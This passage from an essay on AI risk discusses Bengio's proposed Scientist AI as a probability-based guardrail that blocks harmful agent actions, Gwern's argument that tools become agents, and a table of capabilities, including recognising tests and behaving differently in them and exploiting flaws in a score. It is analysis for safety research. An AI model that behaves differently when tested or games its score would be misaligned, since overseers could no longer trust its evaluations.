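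If these conditions are right, developers could avoid the danger by building systems that lack some of the capabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one such system, Scientist AI. They regard an agent as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, and want to keep only the intelligence. One part of Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. It would be designed to explain what people write, rather than to imitate or please them.

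Scientist AI could help researchers and act as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if that probability was too high. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no experiments with a finished system, so it does not show whether a network of this kind could match a frontier model. Somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The proposal therefore depends on controlling how people use the system as well as on how they train it.

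Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons to expect developers to go beyond tools and build agents. The simplest is that agents save time, so a company whose system acts on its own will be faster than one where a person has to approve every trade or line of code. Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run. If so, a system that isn't allowed to make these choices would be less capable as well as less convenient.

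As Branwen expected, developers have so far trained their strongest models with RL and sold them as agents. But his argument is about incentives, which do not make that outcome inevitable. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI can be economically useful without being able to do large scientific projects on its own. Companies that build agents also have a reason to buy a guardrail, because they lose money when their agents break into somebody else's systems. The harder case is a developer that expects a rival to build an agent anyway and hopes to use its own agent to speed up its research. If that developer held back, it might only change who builds the system first.

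### How far supervised training has gone

The table covers each capability in turn.

| Capability | What it adds to over-optimisation | Has supervised training supplied it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge of the world | More plans to choose from, including harmful ones | Yes | GPT-3 |
| Awareness of its own situation | The ability to recognise tests and behave differently in them | Partly | Base models answer questions about themselves better than chance, but chat models do better |
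| Steady pursuit over long tasks | The ability to complete plans with many steps | Unclear | METR's horizons rise quickly, but the recent models all had RL |
| Tools and memory | Effects on the world, feedback, and goals that last between runs | Yes for the skills, while developers supply the connections | *Toolformer*, and networks that improve by reading their own attempts |
| Selection by outcome | Pressure towards whatever scores well, including flaws in the score | Yes, if people filter or label the data by results | Fine-tuning on successful attempts, and requests for a high return |
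| Learning beyond human data | Plans that no person has thought of and may not recognise | In narrow cases | Chess networks surpass people, but open-ended invention remains undemonstrated |
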